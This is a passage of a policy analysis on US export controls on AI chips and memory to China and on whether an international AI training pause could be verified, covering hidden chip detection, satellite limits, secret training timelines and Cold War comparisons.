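| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT | No volume production yet |
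| Packaging | TSMC | Tongfu, CXMT | Little experience with HBM |

The scarcest part sets the output:

AI chips per year = the smaller of (working processor dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

If China doubled its output of processor dies but had no more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output of AI chips would not increase. That is why the United States restricts memory and chipmaking machines as well as finished chips.

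### How the rules changed

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The United States imposed broad restrictions on chips and chipmaking technology in October 2022. A year later it tightened them to cover the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and extended them to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies' overseas offices, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The Dutch restricted ASML's best DUV machines in 2023. The United States banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024.

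President Biden's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send AI chips almost anywhere. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, then took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, a data center in Singapore or Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license and rent them to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that several Southeast Asian countries became top-ten importers of AI chips.

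Trump also loosened the rules on sales to China itself. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing license requests case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what went to American customers, an outside laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the United States. Before Commerce settled the terms, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed on their edits, according to a congressional summary reported by Khaleej Times.

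Beijing's rules were hard to reconcile with these. Washington required Chinese buyers to use licensed H200s inside China, while Beijing told them to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Hong Kong may have received so many of the chips because using them there satisfies both governments' rules, since US export rules count it as part of China but it lies outside the mainland.

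### The rules in December 2026

Nvidia can still apply for H200 licenses but has stopped shipping the chips. It announced this on November 17 without giving a reason. US officials had been investigating a company called Megaspeed for smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In the week of November 23, Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and Nvidia told server makers including Dell to halt shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports*.

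Those four countries and Brazil now need licenses for advanced AI chips under a rule that took effect on November 19. Its main purpose is to limit rented computing. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, explained that Chinese companies should not be able to get around the restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a data center abroad needs a license if they know that the site will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Sites that already do so have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

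The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than the combined speed of about 750 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than 50 years to complete a large training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company could rent 750 at each of many sites, but it would need more than 130 sites to reach 100,000 chips, and the rule adds up the chips in data centers that share their work. The limit is therefore well suited to stopping large training runs, but it would hardly affect small research experiments.

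The rule still has gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, so inspectors would have to check that a customer such as ByteDance was not training something else. Because it restricts exports, it also doesn't cover chips in American data centers. Its legal basis is uncertain, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export and had asked Congress for the authority to control it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In the new rule, BIS claims that the ban has existed since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

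Congress may soon put some export controls into law. By December 4, congressional leaders had cleared three bills to be added to the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Commerce already refuses to license such sales, so the main effect would be to stop a president from changing his mind.
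- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking machines.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House. It would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to chips when it finds a serious security risk. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that this power could cover the rental itself. That would settle most of the legal doubt about the November rule.

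### What Huawei and SMIC can produce

Huawei sent customers samples of its newest AI processor, the Ascend 950PR, in January 2026 and launched a card built around it in March. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of the processors this year, most of them in the second half. The 950PR is mainly for inference, and Huawei scheduled a training version, the 950DT, for the last quarter.

It is unclear how much computing power 750,000 chips would add. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but also gives an estimate that it is 2.8 times as fast as the H20. Since an H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100, that would make the 950PR worth only 0.42 of an H100. Huawei's target is therefore equivalent to between 315,000 and 750,000 H100s. The lower figure is probably closer for training, because the 2.8 figure is based on a compressed number format that favors the newer chip.

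SMIC makes the processor dies with DUV machines. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 of these machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Industry insiders put the yield of SMIC's method at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. An Ascend also takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

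SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. A rough calculation suggests that Huawei's target needs only part of that starting output. If each 950PR uses two dies, as the 910C does, and a wafer holds 80 dies, then at a 40 percent yield each wafer provides enough for 16 chips. Making 750,000 chips in a year would therefore take about 3,900 wafers a month. Doubling the yield would halve the number of wafers needed.

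Yet buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips, and SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Phone processors and other products need the same machines, and the reported capacity may be too high. But the long waits could also be due to a shortage of memory.

### When China will have its own memory

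No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory, has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's stacks work, against about 70 percent at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Huawei sells cards with what it calls its own HBM but doesn't disclose who makes it.

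There is a reasonable case for expecting much more soon. The H100 uses HBM3, so memory one generation behind would be good enough for a chip of that class. CXMT's three factories can already process about 300,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month. It earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it can afford to expand. A new Shanghai factory, due to reach volume production in 2027, will have lines for HBM, and CXMT is also building a packaging plant there for about 30,000 units a month.

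That plant's effect depends a lot on what counts as a unit. Huawei's current card has 112 gigabytes of HBM, which requires about five 24-gigabyte stacks.

| If a unit is | Working stacks per year | Chips supplied per year |
|---|---|---|
| One finished stack | 360,000 | 72,000 |
| One wafer, enough for 60 stacks, of which a quarter work | 5.4 million | About 1.1 million |

The scenario in the second row would use memory wafers equal to only a tenth of CXMT's present capacity. If that estimate is right, China could soon have enough HBM for every Ascend that Huawei planned to make this year. Raising the yield to SK hynix's level would nearly triple the number again.

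Still, a plant rarely reaches full output in its first year, and CXMT has a commercial reason to go slowly. High prices for ordinary memory give its main business a gross margin of almost 85 percent, so it gives up easy profits on every wafer it diverts to HBM. The Chinese government could tell it to make HBM anyway. A modest supply in 2027 and a large one in 2028 seems more likely than either row of the table in full.

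The memory ban also restricts training more than inference. Training chips such as Huawei's need HBM, but some inference chips work with the ordinary memory found in phones, which China makes in huge quantities. This would be useful during a pause that let people keep using existing models.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Early in 2026, the analyst Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire AI chips equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s that year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. His figure excluded rented chips. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so his central estimate equals about 800,000 H100s.

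| Source | Forecast, in H100-equivalents | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | Tens of thousands in mainland China, perhaps 600,000 in Hong Kong |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | A target worth 315,000 to 750,000; actual output unpublished |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips secretly made abroad | 120,000 | No reliable count |

Grunewald expected H200s to make up 60 percent of the total. Washington approved more than enough, but Beijing let in very few. He expected a shortage of HBM to hold Huawei back, but Huawei probably made more chips than he thought, though it may have missed its own target. If the smuggling forecast was about right, the mainland gained between 500,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents, which is within his range. Adding the Hong Kong chips would raise this to between 1.1 million and 1.5 million, above his central estimate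 but still within the range.

By June, the market research firm TrendForce was forecasting that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Estimates of China's past dependence on foreign suppliers differ a good deal. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2025 at 55 percent.

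So the year was a poor test of US controls on chip sales. Beijing could still allow the chips in Hong Kong into the mainland, and it would have a strong reason to if a US pause gave China a chance to catch up.

### Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

Huang has said that US export policy has "already largely backfired" by giving the Chinese market to Huawei. He has a stake in this claim because Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, but some evidence supports it. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April, to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, and gave Huawei early access that it didn't give Nvidia. More customers bring Huawei more money and more programmers to improve its software. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the curbs give China "a window period to grow ourselves".

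However, China wanted its own chips long before the US export controls of October 2022. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) points out that Beijing's 2017 AI plan already identified hardware as a weakness. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing restricted them to protect its chipmakers, which is hard to explain if US controls are the main reason China seeks self-sufficiency.

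Huawei currently has more orders than it can fill, so selling more Nvidia chips to China would add to the country's total supply without reducing Huawei's output much. Over several years, lower sales might reduce Huawei's investment, but the Chinese government could make up the difference.

Software is probably the best example of export controls speeding up China's progress on its own chips. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented, and that developers had trained over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models on Western hardware. Engineers have little reason to struggle with Huawei's tools if they can get Nvidia chips. When they can't, they have to fix the problems, and their fixes help later users of Huawei's Ascend chips.

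The arguments over chipmaking machines are more evenly balanced. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competition. The Hindustan Times adds that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, Shanghai Aishengna might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

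Export controls encourage China to develop its own chipmaking tools, but a copy of ASML's best DUV machine, let alone an EUV machine, would take years to develop and more years to build in quantity. For a pause of a year or two, the lost supply would matter much more than the extra encouragement. A pause of ten years would give Chinese toolmakers time to catch up, and controls that had pushed them to start early might then look like a mistake.

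### Whether the controls make a deal more likely

Export controls give Beijing something to gain from an agreement. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China badly needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". The controls also make a US promise to pause more credible at home, because they reassure people who fear that China would use the time to buy enough chips to take the lead.

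However, new restrictions make China more suspicious. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and these could include new limits on exports of metals such as gallium and germanium. Trump and Xi still met on the day the rule took effect and pledged to cooperate more on AI, so the restrictions have not ended the talks.

Putting the controls into law could make them harder to trade away. A president can suspend a Commerce rule as part of a deal, but he could not lift an 18-month statutory ban on Blackwells unless Congress let him waive it.

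Export controls could also make any future inspections harder. Nvidia's sales leave records in the United States and Taiwan, which would help inspectors count China's chips, while Huawei's chips leave records mainly in China. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that governments can build controls into chips only while a few firms make nearly all of them, and that this period is getting shorter. If US restrictions move China to its own chips sooner, they shorten that period further.

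### What a pause would require, and at what cost

The Commerce Department would first have to stop licensing H200s. This would cost Nvidia little, since its sales guidance already excludes them, but the change would not affect the H200s in Hong Kong. Tightening controls on smuggling, renting and chipmaking would cost more.

**Location checks.** To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit:

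maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a busy network could also cause the delay.

Nvidia already offers customers software for this, so the equipment need not cost much, but the company opposes making it compulsory. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) writes that the act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, adds that the department could settle for periodic audits. A smuggler who knew the date of an audit could return borrowed chips to the building before the auditors came.

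A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing but doesn't stop it from working. To do that, designers would have to build in a lock that disables the chip unless it regularly receives permission to run. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. Governments that wanted to pause in 2027 would have to do without them.

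**Limits on rented chips.** The November rule could prevent a large increase in the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Institute for Progress had projected that this capacity would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The increase alone equals all the computing power mainland China had at the end of 2025.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that other customers would buy the chips. If she is right, most of the cost will fall on data centers in Southeast Asia. Bankers have already paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. A cloud executive complained to the Financial Times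 that nobody knew how to apply for the new licenses. The Commerce Department would need many more staff to process applications and find out who really owns each customer.

A Chinese company might still rent the chips in those data centers through a front company, so American and allied officials would have to keep checking customers throughout the pause.

**Allied cooperation.** The United States can't stop China from making its own chips unless the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea cooperate. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions, which could be extended by 90 days. The Commerce Department would then have to restrict foreign suppliers' machines itself, and would normally refuse licenses for repairs and software updates at the Chinese factories it named. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government's focus was on "making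 sure that the MATCH act will not be passed".

China provides about 20 percent of ASML's sales this year and a larger share of Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's. These companies spend some of that money on the research that keeps them ahead. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics. It could not expand that production without new DUV machines, so carmakers around the world would probably pay more for chips.

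Controls on chipmaking machines would have to start well before a pause to do much good during its first year. If Trump signed the law at the end of December 2026, the restrictions would begin between late May and late August 2027. Wafers take eight months to become finished Ascend chips, so Huawei's deliveries would not fall until early 2028, even if SMIC's machines broke down as soon as ASML stopped repairing them. In practice, the machines would decline gradually.

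### How much time the controls can buy

Once a chip is in China, export controls can't take it back. Washington can only wait for it to wear out, so the stock shrinks only if fewer chips arrive than fail:

new chips per year < share that fail each year × chips in stock

If 10 percent of China's chips failed each year, a stock of 1.8 million H100-equivalents would lose 180,000 in the first year. Meeting Huawei's 2026 target would more than replace them, even at the low estimate of 315,000 H100-equivalents. The table starts from 1.8 million and assumes the same failure rate every year.

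| New supply each year, in H100-equivalents | Stock after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million | 1.1 million | 0.6 million |
| 300,000 | 2.0 million | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
| 800,000 | 3.0 million | 4.3 million | 5.8 million |

The middle row is roughly what strict controls might achieve if Huawei kept producing at the low estimate, and the bottom row is close to Grunewald's forecast for 2026. China's stock would be about a third smaller under strict controls than under loose ones after two years, and less than half as large after ten. The failure rate is a guess, but if it were lower, China's existing chips would matter even more.

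A pause would also remove the main advantage of export controls, which is that a fixed stock of chips falls behind as the frontier advances. Even if China got no new chips, it would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents left after two years, 15 times as many as a secret cluster of 100,000 would need. The controls could keep a long pause from becoming harder to police each year, but whether a short pause held would depend almost entirely on what China did with the chips it already had.

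## Whether hidden chips and secret training could be detected

To learn what China was doing with its existing chips during a pause, inspectors would first have to find them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, compare eight proposals for policing AI agreements and sort the work into three tasks:

- keep chips in monitored data centers from breaking the rules
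- bring every newly made chip under monitoring
- find existing chips that their owners never declared

They expect the third task, finding undeclared chips, to fail first. Inspectors can find these chips only by the traces a site leaves, and smaller sites leave fewer. The other two tasks involve chips that inspectors already know about, which are about as easy to monitor in a small building as in a large one.

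### Known chips and new chips

At a declared site, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of a job to check that it matches what the owner reported. If doubts remained, they could have the power to the whole building cut. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they call the first task solvable. Its drawback is that it would also shut down any existing models running there.

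The second task is manageable because so few companies make the essential parts of AI chips. A secret chip factory would also be larger and easier to spot than a secret data center. But this account fits Nvidia's supply chain better than Huawei's, and American inspectors would need access to factories in China to track Huawei's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not consider how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, which is a large omission for a pause between the United States and China.

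If the second task succeeded, governments would have to do the third only once, at the start. No new chips could reach a hidden site, and the ones already there would gradually wear out. The main danger is chips hidden before the agreement begins.

### What researchers have traced so far

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million "chips" sold worldwide. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales through 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The difference matters to anyone searching for physical chips, because a million missing H100-equivalents could be 400,000 B200s or more than 6 million H20s.

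Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

Tracing 78 percent of the world's AI compute reveals little about China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, or nine-tenths of everything traced. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts all Chinese buyers in a single group, so none of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to them has a named owner. That total also matches an Epoch estimate that left out smuggled chips.

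According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, many of the chips in the 3.36 million figure belong to smaller cloud companies and government-backed national AI projects, which makes the figure less alarming. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is almost useless for China because the whole mainland stock is only about 1.8 million.

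Inspectors also can't tell from an owner's name which building the chips are in. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch had matched only 15 percent of the 20.2 million to known sites. Epoch AI now estimates in its *Methodology* that its database covers 46 percent of the AI compute in operation, as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States. The increase suggests that a small research group can find a lot from public sources if it keeps looking, and intelligence agencies can presumably find more. Still, Epoch has mainly looked for large sites that nobody was trying to hide.

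An inspector who compared chip sales with the chips in use would find a gap even if nobody had cheated. Epoch estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, because companies need months to install new chips.

### How small a site satellites can find

Analysts recognize an AI data center from above mainly by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. At smaller sites, these features are smaller and more ordinary. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the estimates they cite of the number of data centers worldwide.

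| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Data centers of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

According to the paper, satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. Newer chips do slightly more computing with the same power. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI reports for Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, 10 megawatts would run the equivalent of about 12,000 H100 chips, less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

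The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection limit is thin. It comes from one program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say this shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not that it is impossible below that. Epoch AI says that its own search may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and that some large buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

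The authors say that deliberate concealment would make it impossible to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They admit that they studied concealment only briefly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one layer of evidence, alongside public listings of data centers. A government can photograph a rival's territory from orbit without permission, but it would need an agreement to fly aircraft over the site or read the local power company's records.

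Searching for smaller sites also produces more false alarms. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as 100 H100s. If a search covered a million such buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent sites to visit. They could not check them all in a country that allowed only a few inspections a year.

The lower the agreement's limit on training runs, the smaller the sites inspectors need to find. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Performing 10^27 FLOP in a year would take about 79,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, and satellites would have a good chance of finding them. Performing 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only about 80, so satellites would be of hardly any use in enforcing a limit that strict, even though it may be safer.

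### How long a hidden run would take

If inspectors missed one site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, that site, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about four years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the largest training run with a published estimate as of September 2025. That seems slow enough to make a two-year pause safe.

Better methods change the answer. If they divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* each year, a run that begins after *w* years takes

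length of run ≈ 4 years ÷ g^w

With threefold progress a year, a run that began after two years would need a ninth of the original compute and take about five months. With sixtyfold progress a year, a run that began after only one year would take about 24 days.

A violator who waits *w* years starts later but needs a shorter run, so the total time is *w* plus the length of the run. This total is smallest when the run lasts 1/ln *g* years. Epoch AI uses a similar trade-off to estimate the longest training run a developer should be willing to start. The next table shows how soon after the start of the pause the hidden site could finish.

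| Yearly fall in compute needed | To match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | To match a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 16 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.6 years | 7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 11 months | 15 months |

The right-hand column is probably the better guide to the 2026 frontier. If so, the hidden site could match the frozen frontier in three and a half years if progress is threefold, or in 15 months if it is sixtyfold. A two-year pause would end before the site could catch up in the first case, but not in the second. After matching the frontier, a violator would need more time to go beyond it.

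Two corrections to these times roughly cancel. Epoch rates the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice the speed assumed here, because it counts calculations on shorter, 8-bit numbers, which it believes most frontier training now uses. If the hidden site used them too, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP begun at once would take two years instead of four. But if experiments and failed attempts used as much compute as the final run, the whole project would still take four years.

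### Which rate of progress to believe

The lower estimates of algorithmic progress agree quite well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources whose figures imply roughly threefold to fourfold progress a year, though one of them is a guess by Amodei. The best-known threefold estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. He drew a line through the models that achieved each level of capability with the least compute, and found that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI favors an estimate of several-fold progress a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing some statistical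 assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Scher's range is worth taking seriously because he measured catching up, which is what a secret project trying to reach a frozen frontier would be doing. However, companies that caught up between 2023 and 2025 could learn from new American models the whole time, and during a pause there would be no new ones to learn from. Those companies also had many more chips for experiments than a hidden site would. The rate during a pause would therefore probably be lower than Scher's, but nobody has observed a pause in which to measure it.

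### Why some plans restrict research

The calculation assumes that the hidden team gets every improvement in methods without having to develop it. That would be fairly realistic if the pause stopped only large training runs, because thousands of researchers elsewhere would continue to publish papers that the team could read.

This is why Scher and colleagues' draft agreement restricts research as well as training. Peter Barnett, who works at the same institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that a government would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If limits slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hidden site would need seven years instead of three and a half to match a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

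Research limits would be hard to enforce and might also miss much of the progress. Epoch thinks most of the gain may come from better training data, which a ban on new algorithms would not restrict. If so, inspectors would have to watch companies that write and sell training data, including some that have never trained a frontier model.

Without such limits, the site that inspectors have to find keeps getting smaller. A year-long training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 40,000 H100-equivalents today. If training became three times as efficient each year, 10,000 would be enough after 15 months. If it became sixty times as efficient each year, 10,000 would be enough after four months. Satellites might miss a site of that size.

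### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's grade | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of known chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; violators face no credible punishment |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones; developers learn to train across many small sites; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries or relations break down |
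| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less training compute, or models gain dangerous abilities by running for longer; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive without human help |

Most of the reversible losses result from political decisions. A state that refuses inspections this year could accept them next year if its leaders became frightened enough. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other. Hidden chips are harder to deal with, but a government that changed its mind could still hand them over. Algorithmic progress can't be reversed this way, because researchers would still know the better methods.

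A dangerous model is hard to take back once it is trained, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and a developer that deleted them all would have no known way to prove it to a rival government.

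His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help develop a harmful successor, or that someone could modify to do so. Some existing models may meet that definition, and if they do, at least one of the losses he considers almost irreversible has already happened.

These grades are Barnett's judgments, and he doesn't claim to know where the points of no return are. He wants governments to act early because nobody can identify those points in advance. That advice would apply equally in any year, so it doesn't help much in deciding when to begin a pause. It better supports the preparations he recommends, such as recording where chips are, requiring new ones to report their location and making companies disclose what their models can do. These measures would cost far less than a pause and would make undeclared chips easier to find if a pause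 began.

### Staff, power and years of secrecy

A hidden program would need a large power supply as well as chips. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and that the equipment to supply it would be hard to hide wherever the chips were. It says governments could probably find every site that mattered as long as frontier training takes more than 100,000 chips. The argument's weak point is its reliance on that threshold, because the paper accepts that better algorithms would gradually allow frontier training with fewer chips.

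The shortage of skilled people may be a more lasting obstacle to secret training. The same authors estimate that only hundreds or low thousands of people can improve frontier algorithms, though they say broader definitions would give a much larger figure. Rivals would know many of these people by name. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers to a secret program without anyone noticing.

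The chance of keeping a secret falls quickly as more people share it. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of exposing the program in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is

(1 − p)^(n × t)

| Team | Yearly chance that each person exposes it | Chance of staying secret for 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 1% | 0.2% |
| 200 people | 0.1% | 55% |
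| 20 people | 1% | 55% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show what the reply depends on. A state that watches its scientists closely and punishes leaks severely might lower the chance to 0.1 percent. A team that used AI models for most of the research might need only 20 people. Either change would turn near-certain exposure into a roughly even chance of staying hidden.

The Soviet biological weapons program is also a reason for some caution. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments suspected this but didn't learn how large the program was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A large AI program would be easier to find because it would need as much electricity as a small city, which biological laboratories don't. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use far less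 power, so finding it would be much more like finding the Soviet laboratories.

How long a secret project lasts matters as much as how many people work on it. With threefold progress, the team in the earlier example would have to keep its secret for three and a half years to match a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. With sixtyfold progress, it would need only 15 months, and the chips would have to run for the last three. Inspectors would then have less time to notice the site and fewer chances to hear from someone who worked there.

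### How much cheating to tolerate

No combination of these methods would give either government certainty, so each would have to decide how much undetected cheating it could accept. War on the Rocks compares this with the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Each side's number reflected how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

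An AI pause could make an exception like the one for underground nuclear tests. It could ban only training runs so large that satellites, sales records and employees would probably reveal them, and allow small-scale research. Washington and Beijing could check that agreement with far fewer inspectors. But the nuclear exception was safer in one respect, because underground testing did not make atmospheric tests easier to hide. AI research outside the agreement would make secret training easier to hide every year, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit on training size or accept a short pause.

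## What the Cold War space race does and does not show

The Trump administration usually draws its Cold War lessons for AI from the space race rather than the test ban. The introduction to its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reprinted in CNAS (2025), calls on the United States and its allies to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The space race, offered here as a reason to keep going at full speed, included a good deal of stopping and negotiating. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission with the Soviet Union, the two governments signed a treaty limiting what either could do in space, and both stopped flying crews for at least 18 months.

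### From Sputnik to the last Apollo flight

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit. It weighed only 84 kilograms, but the rocket that carried it was an intercontinental missile, so Soviet warheads would soon be able to reach American cities. Within a year Congress created NASA and voted about $1 billion for education, much of it for science, mathematics and foreign languages.

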